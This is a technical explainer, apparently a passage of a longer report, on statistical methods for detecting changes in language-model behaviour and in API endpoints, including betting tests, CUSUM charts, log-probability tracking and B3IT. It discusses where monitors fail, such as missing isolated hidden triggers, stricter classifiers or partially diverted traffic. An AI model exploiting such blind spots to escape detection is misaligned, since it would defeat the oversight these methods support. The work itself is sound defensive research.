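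Divergence was not a dependable measure of quality either. Qwen's average accuracy was higher after the arithmetic task than after the bank statements, even though its divergence was about seven times as large. Paula and colleagues also trained the models on the tasks in reverse order. Across all 18 results, higher divergence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68), but the correlation was −0.85 in the original order and only −0.29 in the reverse order. The 18 results come from three models, so even the overall correlation is weak evidence about other models.

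These measurements use the probabilities of a single next token, not categories of complete answers. The two could differ greatly in this study, because the multiple-choice training examples had only the option letter as the target. A model that used to begin with "The answer is B" and now begins with "B" would have a very different next-token distribution but give the same answer. Some of the divergence may therefore reflect a change of format. Sorting repeated complete answers into categories would show how much of the divergence changed the answers users receive.

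## Deciding whether a difference is a real change

A system whose answers vary can answer the same question differently on two dates even if it hasn't changed. This makes it misleading to ask each question once in January and once in February and count how often the two answers fall in different categories, which is a common way to compare dates. If a system refuses a request 90% of the time and otherwise complies, two of its answers match with probability Σp² = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so they differ 18% of the time when nothing has changed.

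### Self-disagreement

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic of this kind for checking updates. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, a framework for weighing what a deployed system delivers against its costs and failures. The statistic is

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. The operator estimates D on a fixed set of requests.

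The formula assumes that a given version always produces the same outcome for the same request. If an unchanged system instead splits 90/10 between two outcomes on each of 200 requests, two runs would differ on about 36 of them. Abbas and colleagues say that a nonzero D is not a failure in itself, because an update may improve outcomes, and that D is meant to show which requests need inspection. Here the operator would inspect about 36 pairs of answers that differ only by chance.

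Disagreement can also look low after a real change. If a system moves from a 60/40 split between two answers to 90/10, answers from the two dates differ 42% of the time. Two answers from the old version differ more often, 48% of the time.

Comparing the figure with self-disagreement solves both problems. For response distributions p and q, the expected disagreement between dates is 1 − Σp_k q_k. Subtracting the average self-disagreement of the two dates leaves

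½ Σ_k (p_k − q_k)²

which is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the example it is 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09. Estimating self-disagreement takes at least two repeats of each probe on each date. The corrected estimate still varies around zero in an unchanged system, so the tester needs to know how large a difference chance can produce.

### A permutation test

If nothing changed between two dates, the date attached to each answer is an arbitrary label. A permutation test uses this fact. The tester first computes the difference between the dates, such as the change in average entropy or the average Jensen–Shannon divergence. A program then pools the answers to each probe, deals them at random into a "January" and a "February" pile of the original sizes, and recomputes the difference. It does this thousands of times. The p-value is

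p = (1 + shuffles with a difference at least as large) / (1 + all shuffles)

where the 1 stands for the real arrangement. A small p-value means that shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the one observed.

In the example below, each probe is run eight times on each date. The sixteen answers from two dates can be divided into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways, few enough for a program to check them all and calculate an exact p-value. The splits show refusals and compliances, and the entropy test covers both increases and decreases in entropy.

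| Probe | January | February | Change in entropy, bits | p | Divergence, bits | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/1 | 1/7 | 0 | 1 | 0.456 | 0.010 |
| B | 8/0 | 4/4 | +1 | 0.077 | 0.311 | 0.077 |
| Average of A and B | | | +0.5 | 0.077 | 0.384 | 0.0009 |

Probe A has eight refusals and eight compliances in total. Only 130 of the 12,870 arrangements separate them at least as sharply as the real dates do, which gives p = 0.010 for the divergence. The entropy test cannot detect this change, because whenever one pile has k refusals, the other has 8 − k, so the two piles have equal entropy in every shuffle.

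One probe can establish little on its own. Probe B's entropy rose from the minimum to the maximum for two categories, yet all four compliances fall on the same date in 990 arrangements. If a second probe changed in exactly the same way, the p-value would fall to 0.003 for the average change in entropy and 0.006 for the average divergence. The p-value for entropy is slightly lower because a change in entropy has a sign, so both probes would have to move in the same direction by chance.

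The program has to shuffle answers within each probe. Shuffling across probes would mix answers to a question that the system always refuses with answers to one that it always answers, and the resulting large differences would hide a real change. Shuffling also accounts for the small-sample bias of entropy and divergence, because the shuffled groups are the same sizes as the real ones and so have the same bias when nothing has changed. A tester who computes both measures should choose the main one beforehand, because reporting whichever p-value is smaller raises the risk of a false alarm.

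The test assumes that, if the system has not changed, each answer could equally have come from either date. This may not hold if server load differed between the dates. With several days on each side, the tester can shuffle whole days instead of single answers. Five days before and five after give 252 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. The tester can check whether this is necessary by running null tests, which compare baseline assessments with each other. These should give p-values below 0.05 about one time in twenty, and a much higher rate means that answers from the same day are not independent.

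### The cost of looking repeatedly

If a system's behaviour hasn't changed, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one comparison out of twenty on average. Over thirty independent daily checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A tester who checks ten behaviours every day for a month makes 300 comparisons and should expect about 15 false alarms.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks. With thirty daily checks, each one needs a p-value below 0.0017 to signal a change. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. However, the tester has to fix the number of checks in advance, and detecting a real change on any one day takes stronger evidence.

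Many testers instead combine each day's answers with all the earlier ones and test the full set again. These tests share data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) measures a closely related error in simulations of updates meant to change only certain declared behaviours. The simulated updates had a "leakage" of exactly 2%, the most the test tolerated. An ordinary one-sided confidence bound, recomputed after every five samples, wrongly certified 33% of them as within tolerance, although its nominal error rate was 5%. Two methods designed for repeated testing wrongly certified 0.05% and 3.3%.

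### Sequential tests

A sequential test stays valid however often the tester checks the results. One way to build such a test is to treat the evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the system has changed. If it has not changed, the bets are fair, so the gambler cannot expect to profit.

Suppose that a system's refusal rate was 10% and the tester wants to know whether it has risen to about 20%. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Each refusal multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each other answer multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 = 0.889. At the old refusal rate the average multiplier is

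0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1

so expected wealth stays at 1. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The tester can check after every answer and announce a change as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole series. Six refusals in the first fifteen answers would be enough, since 2⁶ × 0.889⁹ is about 22. If the refusal rate has really doubled, the alarm takes roughly 70 answers on average.

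This guarantee can also require many samples. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, the more general sequential method needed a median of 2,340 samples to certify an update whose leakage was half the tolerated level, while one designed for a single tolerance declared in advance needed a median of 1,070.

The method is less suitable when the change comes late, because the gambler usually loses money while the refusal rate stays at 10%. After 100 answers at that rate, the gambler's typical wealth is about 0.025. If the rate then doubled, the wealth would take about 80 more answers to return to its starting value of 1.

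### Cumulative-sum charts

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this delay by never letting the evidence fall below its starting point. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The chart uses the logarithm of the gambler's multiplier as the score s_t for each answer, here +0.693 for a refusal and −0.118 for any other answer, and updates a running total:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + s_t)

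The total starts at zero and returns to zero whenever it would become negative. One refusal followed by six other answers brings it back to zero, while frequent refusals make it climb. The tester raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold h.

Unlike the sequential test above, the chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if the system never changes. The threshold, h, controls how often this happens. In this example, an h of 6.9 ensures an average of at least 1,000 answers between false alarms, and an h of 9.2 ensures at least 10,000. Detecting a doubling of the refusal rate would take roughly 150 answers with the lower threshold and 200 with the higher one. At 50 answers a day, using the higher threshold would therefore increase the average time between false alarms from at least 20 days to at least 200, while delaying detection by about one day.

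These figures depend on knowing the old refusal rate. If the true rate was 14.5% instead of 10%, the total would no longer tend to fall before a change, and false alarms would become frequent. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a study of radio signals, deals with the same problem by subtracting a constant from every score, which reduces false alarms but makes small changes harder to detect.

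Theory sets a minimum for the average delay at a given false-alarm rate, and CUSUM approaches it when false alarms are very rare and the tester knows both distributions. In practice the gap can be large. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer to find where a model begins to make things up. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate. A CUSUM with learned scores took 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the cases it caught, and a simpler detector took 31.

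A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still miss most real changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 2,000 shuffled versions of the data to set alarm thresholds so that 5% of unchanged series would raise an alarm. The best monitor in that comparison detected only 6.7% of the real changes, little more than the 5% expected by chance. In a second experiment, performance also declined in the conversations meant to show normal behaviour, and in most settings no threshold met the 5% target.

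Xie suggests responding to an alarm with measures such as an audit, human review, a fallback system or suspending one feature. If the change is real, the old baseline no longer describes the system and the tester has to build a new one.

### A betting test for behavioural shift

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied the betting approach to language models without assuming a known refusal rate or a particular kind of change. Their test sends each new prompt to the old and the new version, and a program scores both answers from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network φ learns from earlier prompts how the two sets of scores differ. For each new pair of scores, b from the old version and b′ from the new one, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

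[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

The test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20, which corresponds to a 5% error rate. The network must set its bet before it receives the new pair, so it trains only on earlier pairs. If the versions behave identically, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average, and the wealth does not grow on average. If the network finds a difference that increases the wealth by a steady 3% per pair, the wealth reaches 20 after about 100 pairs.

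The tolerance ε allows small differences. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any network of the chosen type can produce. If this distance is at most ε, the top of the fraction averages at most 1 + ε. Since exp(ε) is never smaller than 1 + ε, the gambler still cannot expect to profit.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) on 50,000 unsafe answers to remove their safety behaviour. They saved ten versions of each model during training and compared them with the original, using prompts that tend to draw toxic text. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. When the researchers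 compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Richter and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, all of which made it more toxic. They set the tolerance, ε, at 0.0038 by measuring how far the original model moved when they changed only its settings, including raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2. With up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five retrained models in every run. Detection became rarer as ε approached a model's actual distance from the original. For one model, 3 of 24 runs raised a false alarm at two of the tolerances. They put the probability of such a result at no more than 8.6%, which is the chance of exactly three false alarms. The chance of three or more is 11.6%, so the result is even less surprising than they suggest.

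The translation experiment compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. BLEU, a score based on words and phrases shared with a reference translation, averaged 0.168 for Llama 3 and 0.297 for Aya. Adding a few worked examples to Llama 3's prompt raised its average to 0.177, and the researchers used the distance between its scores with and without the examples as the tolerance. The test detected the switch to Aya in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

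The same procedure gave a very different result with larger models. Worked examples raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.079 to 0.121, which made the tolerance about eight times as large. The test then found no significant difference between that model without the examples and a larger Aya model, which scored 0.123. A 55% improvement in the average score therefore counted as no change, because the reference used to set the tolerance had changed so much.

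Richter and colleagues also ran an ordinary test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on the accumulated data after every batch of 25 prompts. In 24 runs per model, it raised two false alarms (8.3%) for each of two models and none for the third, while their own test raised at most one (4.2%) per model. A test with a true error rate of 5% would raise two or more false alarms in about a third of such 24-run experiments, so the 33% in *Where Did the Update Go?* is much better evidence of the danger of repeating an ordinary test as data accumulate.

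In the toxicity experiments, the network receives only the scores, not the prompts, so the test would miss opposite changes that cancel out across prompts. Richter and colleagues warn that it also misses very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that general prompts never set off. The test also needs answers from the old version, either live or stored.

Later researchers have applied betting to continuous monitoring. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a deployed model's accumulated errors as evidence, and *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) covers data such as text. Related methods monitor provider endpoints or help developers decide whether to adopt an update.

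### Changes that matter

A statistically significant change may still be too small to matter. If the system used earlier to compare probes and repeats were tested with 200 fixed probes, each repeated 50 times, a rise of 1 percentage point in its refusal rate would be 2.4 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. How much change is acceptable depends on what the system is for, not on the test's minimum detectable change.

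*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tests. The first checks whether a distribution has changed at all. The second checks whether performance has dropped by more than τ, a limit chosen because a larger drop would matter clinically. The paper discusses diagnostic and predictive models and leaves out language models, but the distinction applies equally to both.

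Failing to find a drop larger than the tolerance τ does not show that the drop is smaller than τ. If τ is 3 points, a confidence interval for the drop from 0.2 to 1.8 shows a negligible change, and one from 3.5 to 6.5 shows a change that matters. An interval from −0.6 to 4.6 includes drops both smaller and larger than τ, so the tester needs more data.

The tester should set the tolerance before seeing the results, since it is easy to find a 4-point rise acceptable once it has happened. Abbas and colleagues base the tolerance on how the system is used. Their failure budgets are moderate for a research assistant, whose users can often check its answers, and extremely low for severe errors by a clinical assistant. They want the budgets to hold for each affected group as well as on average. They also argue that operators, who benefit from loose limits, should not set them alone and should at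 least publish their reasons.

### Testing an update before adopting it

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) turns tolerances into a procedure for accepting updates. The operator first writes a "production contract" with measurable requirements, then groups test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, so that a good average cannot hide a failure in one group. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with the contract, and any violation blocks the update until someone has reviewed it. The paper's example contract for a coding assistant requires that more than 95% of database code passes its tests, that all structured output has the right format, and that no code violates security rules.

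These limits need a stated sample size and error rate. A system that passes 97% of the time has only a 54% chance of passing all 20 tests in a run, and a single failure lowers its result to 95%. A limit of zero violations becomes stricter as the test grows, because a system with a 1% violation rate has an 18% chance of failing a test with 20 answers and a 63% chance of failing one with 100. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that calibrating them is an open problem.

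Their trial ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one for safe encoding the next. They take this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation. If the model makes this error in 20% of its answers, three runs a day would show no errors on the first day and at least one on the second about a quarter of the time.

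*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) provides an error guarantee for deciding whether an update has changed a model's accuracy. Each prompt scores +1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score, θ, is the change in accuracy. With a tolerance of δ, the update is "improved" if θ is above δ, "worsened" if it is below −δ, and "negligible" in between. An unchanged system produces +1 and −1 equally often, so chance disagreements cancel on average, but they still add noise. For a system that is right 90% of the time on every prompt, θ would vary by about 3 percentage points with 200 prompts and one answer per version. The guarantee covers only the answers generated, so a small test still needs repeats.

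The method, SOLD, uses a judge to predict every outcome and asks people to label one prompt at a time until betting tests settle the decision. In simulations with 3,000 prompts and a 5-point tolerance, reaching a decision on a 7-point improvement took up to 1,535 labels with an 84.1% accurate judge and 518 with a 99.9% accurate one. An overconfident judge could nearly double the number of labels needed unless the program corrected the judge's probabilities along the way.

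*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents an earlier method that tests whether an update is worse by more than a tolerance and bases its estimate on labels alone. In simulations that SOLD's developers designed, this method needed an average of 2.88 times as many labels as SOLD.

Adopting updates without such a test is riskier when a system makes many in a row. *PACE* (2026) studies agents that edit themselves and compares a betting test with a simple rule that keeps any edit with a higher score. Of the edits the simple rule kept, between 33% and 53% were not real improvements. In one experiment with a small model, the rule kept about 15 edits, and accuracy on new questions ended lower than it started. The betting test accepted the one real improvement and no false ones at every error level from 1% to 10%, and with test sets of 20 to 80 questions.

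## Detecting unannounced changes behind an API

A full assessment with hundreds of probes costs too much to run every hour, so a change can go unnoticed between assessments. The provider's documentation often doesn't show it either. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API and seven hosts that run other companies' models. Eight of the nine companies keep a public changelog, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in it, and only two publish a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. DeepSeek moved its alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months without renaming it. Among the hosts, only Together AI states the number format it uses to run each model.

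Customers can test for changes themselves. The methods below show only whether the model at an endpoint (the address where one provider serves one model) has changed. They do not classify answers as refusals or compliance, so the requests can be short and meaningless, and most of the methods are cheap enough to run hourly or daily.

### Log-probability tracking

A log probability is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a token. Some APIs return it for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens at each position. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send an endpoint the single letter "x" and request one output token with its log probabilities.

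Log probabilities reveal small changes that are hard to see in sampled answers. If a token's probability rises from 60% to 62%, the log probability returned with each response rises from −0.511 to −0.478, apart from rounding noise. A tester who could only count sampled tokens would need about 9,400 answers on each date for an 80% chance of detecting the same rise.

Log probabilities vary between identical requests for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature zero, so the method compares averages. It takes the same number of responses from two periods and computes

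S = (1/V) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

where V is the number of different tokens in the returned lists, and ā_i and b̄_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. If a response's list omits a token, the program assigns it the lowest log probability in that list, since the true value cannot be higher. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models. They made these versions by training the models for 1 to 512 steps, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. They also tested two other methods. One compares accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other, model equality testing, compares longer texts. Each comparison used ten responses per prompt from the original model and ten from the altered one.

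| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, input / output | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 / 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 / 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 / 20,000 | $146 |

AUC here is the probability that an altered model gets a higher change score than an unaltered one. Log-probability tracking is more than 2,000 times cheaper than the algebra questions, but the evidence that it is also more accurate is weak because their intervals overlap. The yearly costs are based on sending each prompt once an hour, so ten new responses take ten hours to collect. Collecting ten every hour would cost ten times as much, or about $1.40 a year for log-probability tracking.

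All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA training. One LoRA step changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training.

The main obstacle is that most services withhold log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. These included all available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. OpenAI withholds them for GPT-6 Astra. A provider can also obstruct the method by disallowing very short answers. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

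### How often endpoints change

Chauvin and colleagues also queried 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025. In the table, one endpoint-year means one endpoint observed for a year, or two endpoints observed for six months each.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
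| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

If every endpoint changed at the overall rate, OpenAI's would be expected to show about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. OpenAI's endpoints therefore seem to have been more stable than average. The lack of changes at Hyperbolic and DeepSeek is much weaker evidence of stability, because Hyperbolic would have had about a one in five chance of showing none at that rate, and DeepSeek had only one endpoint, observed for about five weeks.

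The survey counted only large shifts. The researchers computed S for each pair of neighbouring windows of 24 responses, about a day each, and flagged a change when S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1.0. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. Many of the small changes in TinyChange would not have met this threshold, and a change that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks might not have either.

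Nobody has independently confirmed the count of 37 changes. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Nebius did say it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 changes occurred in both the free and the paid version of an endpoint. At least one, at Chutes, was probably superficial, because the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, so publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that a host will keep serving it in the same way.

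### Model equality testing

Where an API returns only text, the tester can compare the texts themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one sample of answers from a reference and one from the endpoint, and measure how alike the answers are within and between the samples. If k(y, y′) is a similarity score for two answers to the same prompt, the distance between the samples is

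mean k within the reference + mean k within the endpoint − 2 × mean k between them

This quantity is called the maximum mean discrepancy. If k is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, it equals Σ(p_k − q_k)², twice the corrected disagreement from the previous section. Long answers are almost never identical, so Gao and colleagues count the positions where two texts have the same token. "You have 30 days" and "You have 14 days" match in three of four words. A permutation test can again provide the p-value.

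The method was tested on models that had been quantised or watermarked. Watermarking alters a model's choice of words so that a program can later recognise the text. With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and up to 50 tokens per answer, the median power was 77.4%, but power was much lower for the change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. When the model was replaced with a different one, the test always detected the change, except for some pairs of Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

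In summer 2024 they audited 31 endpoints from nine providers serving four of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

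These failures show that the endpoints differed from the published model, but the difference may have existed from the start. To test for drift, the tester compares an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the method's power to detect quantisation in smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, its false-alarm rate. It also found large distances between deployments of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because serving software differs. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing whether an endpoint falls outside the range of legitimate ways to serve a model. In its basic configuration, the audit met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest endpoints. It took a few hundred requests to detect a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model. The audit also needs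 a few minutes of computing on the tester's own graphics chip.

### B3IT and nearly tied tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that is almost as sensitive as log-probability tracking but uses only the returned text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token.

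Low temperature magnifies small changes to a tie between the top two tokens. Suppose the two have equal scores and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At T = 1, the probability of that token rises from 50% to 50.25%, too small a change to detect from a few answers. At T = 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at T = 0.001 to 99.995%. If the scores had differed by 1 before the update, the top token would be chosen almost every time at these low temperatures, both before and after the update. Exact ties should be very rare in theory, but models round their scores, which makes ties more common, and varying server load can reverse the order of two close scores.

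To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose first output token varies between repeats. The tester then collects fifty more answers to each as a reference. A later check compares three new answers to each of five border inputs with that reference.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues average the total variation between the new answers and the reference over all five prompts. If the model was evenly split between two tokens on a prompt, the total variation for that prompt is 0.25 on average if nothing has changed and 0.5 if the model now always gives the same one of the two tokens. The simplest rule would raise an alarm if a token appeared on only one of the two dates. But three answers from an unchanged, evenly split model agree 25% of the time, so at least one of five such prompts would set off a false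 alarm in 76% of checks.

On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for a complete check every hour. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at the same price. Model equality testing at temperature zero reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year.

In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. This rate is not directly comparable with the 0.86 from log-probability tracking because the endpoints and thresholds differed. A detected change may also have been public. One of the eight matched an entry in Together AI's changelog, which records that on 29 January the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one.

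After a change, the tester has to search for border inputs again, because an update usually breaks the tie. The prompt then always produces the same token and can no longer reveal small changes. The old model's border inputs are little help in finding new ones. In the researchers' data, a prompt that was a border input on one endpoint had 2.40 times the odds of being one on another endpoint with the same model, but only 1.07 times the odds if the other endpoint had a different model. However, the search is cheap, and setting up an endpoint in the live trial cost $0.0045 on average.

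The search for a border input can also fail. Even with up to 2,000 prompts, it succeeded on only 78% of 131 endpoints. B3IT also requires access to the first token the model produces, which was unavailable for two OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock because the service hid their reasoning.

### Stability Monitor

Stability Monitor uses one fixed set of prompts for every model, so the tester does not need a new search after a change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe how it builds a "fingerprint" from 800 requests, each only a few tokens long. A program converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. For each prompt, it then compares the old answers x with the new answers y using the energy distance,

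2 × mean‖x − y‖ − mean‖x − x′‖ − mean‖y − y′‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two embeddings, and x′ and y′ are other answers from the same fingerprints as x and y. The result is near zero when answers from different dates are no further apart than answers from the same date. If the distance were simply 0 for answers in the same category and 1 for all others, the formula would again give Σ(p_k − q_k)².

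The program compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline by adding up the energy distances over all prompts and computing a p-value with a permutation test. It combines the p-values with a sequential method related to betting tests. When the evidence passes a threshold, the program records a change and makes the newest fingerprint the baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they ran themselves, taking a new fingerprint every hour. They made one change at a time while the monitor was running.

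| What changed | Example | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Number format | Qwen2.5-14B, 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The temperature change took 14,400 requests to detect. In the earlier example of two tokens whose scores differ by 1, this change would raise the higher-scoring token's probability only from 81% to 84%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also reports that neighbouring temperatures were indistinguishable with eight answers. In normal use, Stability Monitor takes a fingerprint every few hours, so an alarm at the 18th fingerprint could take several days.

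The monitor raised no false alarms in these tests. But the paper shows only one example of each kind of change and gives no detection rates, so the results do not establish how reliably the method works.

Leshin and colleagues then monitored several providers of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered a change event. In a two-day comparison of selected providers, each provider's fingerprints were closer to one another than to any other provider's, so a tester could tell which provider was serving the model. In December, the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

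DeepInfra may not have updated the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues note that a provider may spread requests over different machines, which makes it hard to tell a change from constant instability. For such an endpoint, a baseline built from responses collected at several hours on several days should raise fewer alarms than a single fingerprint.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the tester sends | What the program compares | Cost | Access needed |
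|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x", for one token | Average log probabilities | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Log probabilities |
| Model equality testing | 20 to 25 prompts, ten times each | Tokens or characters at each position | Under $1 per audit | Text |
| B3IT | Five border inputs, three times each, for one token | Which first tokens appear, and how often | $2.20 a year for an hourly check | Text, including the first token, and control of temperature |
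| Stability Monitor | Fixed prompts, 800 requests in all | Energy distance between embeddings | 800 short answers per fingerprint | Text |

The yearly prices use GPT-4.1 rates of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Hourly B3IT checks would cost $0.52 a year on average for the cheaper endpoints in the live trial.

The choice of method often depends on what access the API gives testers. With GPT-6 Astra, testers cannot track log-probabilities, and they cannot use the usual form of B3IT because they cannot set the temperature. They would have to use one of the two more expensive methods, with short answers and low reasoning effort to limit the cost. Contracts can also restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either prohibit benchmarking or ban competing uses in terms broad enough that they might cover benchmarking.

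### From an alarm to a full assessment

An alarm means that the probabilities of some tokens have changed. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of training, which users may never notice. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on programming problems (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart but equally inaccurate because they failed in different ways. An alarm also does not show whether refusals rose or fell, or what caused the change.

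Behaviour can change without triggering an alarm. The test prompt "x" should pass any safety classifier, so a stricter classifier could block many medical questions without affecting the log probabilities. Methods that examine only the first token can miss a change that shortens long answers. Tests sent directly to the provider also cannot detect changes to the operator's own system prompt, tools or documents.

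A monitor may also miss a change that affects only some requests. Suppose a provider sends a share ε of requests to another model, and an answer from that model gives it away with probability q. The chance that m requests all miss it is about exp(−mεq), so keeping this chance below δ takes

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests. With 10% of traffic diverted, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 60 requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* uses this formula for a model that a host has quantised to 4 bits. In its control test, up to 3% of answers looked suspicious even though both configurations were identical. That would be about two answers in 60, so a single suspicious answer is not enough for an alarm.

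Because of these limits, the methods are most useful for deciding when to run a full assessment. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking for this purpose. *You've Changed* (2025) argues that an alarm helps developers even if it doesn't identify the cause, because they know to check the model first when their application starts to behave differently.

After an alarm, the tester should first repeat the check to see whether the change persists, then run the full set of probes and compare the answers with those stored from the last assessment. A false alarm leads to one extra assessment, for example 1,000 requests for 200 probes with five repeats. After a confirmed change, the tester should set a new baseline for the monitor but keep the original behavioural answers so that a series of small changes remains visible.

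Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar division for regulation. The provider would have to update its documentation if answers to a large fixed set of prompts shifted measurably. A full re-evaluation would be needed only if capabilities changed beyond a set limit, refusals changed significantly on a fixed safety test, or a dangerous new capability appeared. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations and leave open how to calibrate them.

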